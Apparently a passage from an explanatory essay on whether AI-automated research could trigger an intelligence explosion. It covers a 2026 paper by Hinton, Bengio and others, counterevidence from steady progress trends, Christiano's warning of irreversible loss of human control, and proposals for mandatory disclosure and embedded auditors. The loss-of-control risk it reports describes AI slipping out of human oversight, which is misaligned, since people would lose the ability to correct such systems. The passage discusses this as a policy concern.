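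Later that month, 22 researchers published a paper that interpreted the record very differently. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to GovAI's summary of their argument, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automating their jobs could add the equivalent of millions more. Better systems would then help build still better ones, and years of progress might take only months. 정 reports their tentative estimate, extrapolated from recent trends, that within two years AI could handle most research projects that now take months.

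If duplicated work meant that progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousand times as many researchers would make it about 32 times faster. Ten years of progress would then take less than four months, provided there was enough computing power for all their experiments. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Hinton and his co-authors accept that limited hardware, work that resists automation, or diminishing returns to research could slow an intelligence explosion or prevent it.

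Naam has the better case about what has happened so far. The Epoch index has risen at a steady pace since 2024, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling in speed. But we would also expect a steady trend shortly before an explosion if the speedup stays small until AI does nearly all of the research. So the steady trend is weak evidence against the paper's forecast, though a steeper trend would have been much stronger evidence for it.

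People who expect gradual change can still be alarmed by it. Christiano had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He could have reached that view without changing his mind about speed. The example where AI output triples every year is slow by his test, yet in it AI grows from about 1 percent of the world economy to half of it in four years.

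Hinton and his co-authors want governments to collect better evidence. InfoCom reports that they would require companies to disclose how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, how they divide their research spending, and when they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They would also place auditors inside the companies to check figures that outsiders now have to take on trust.
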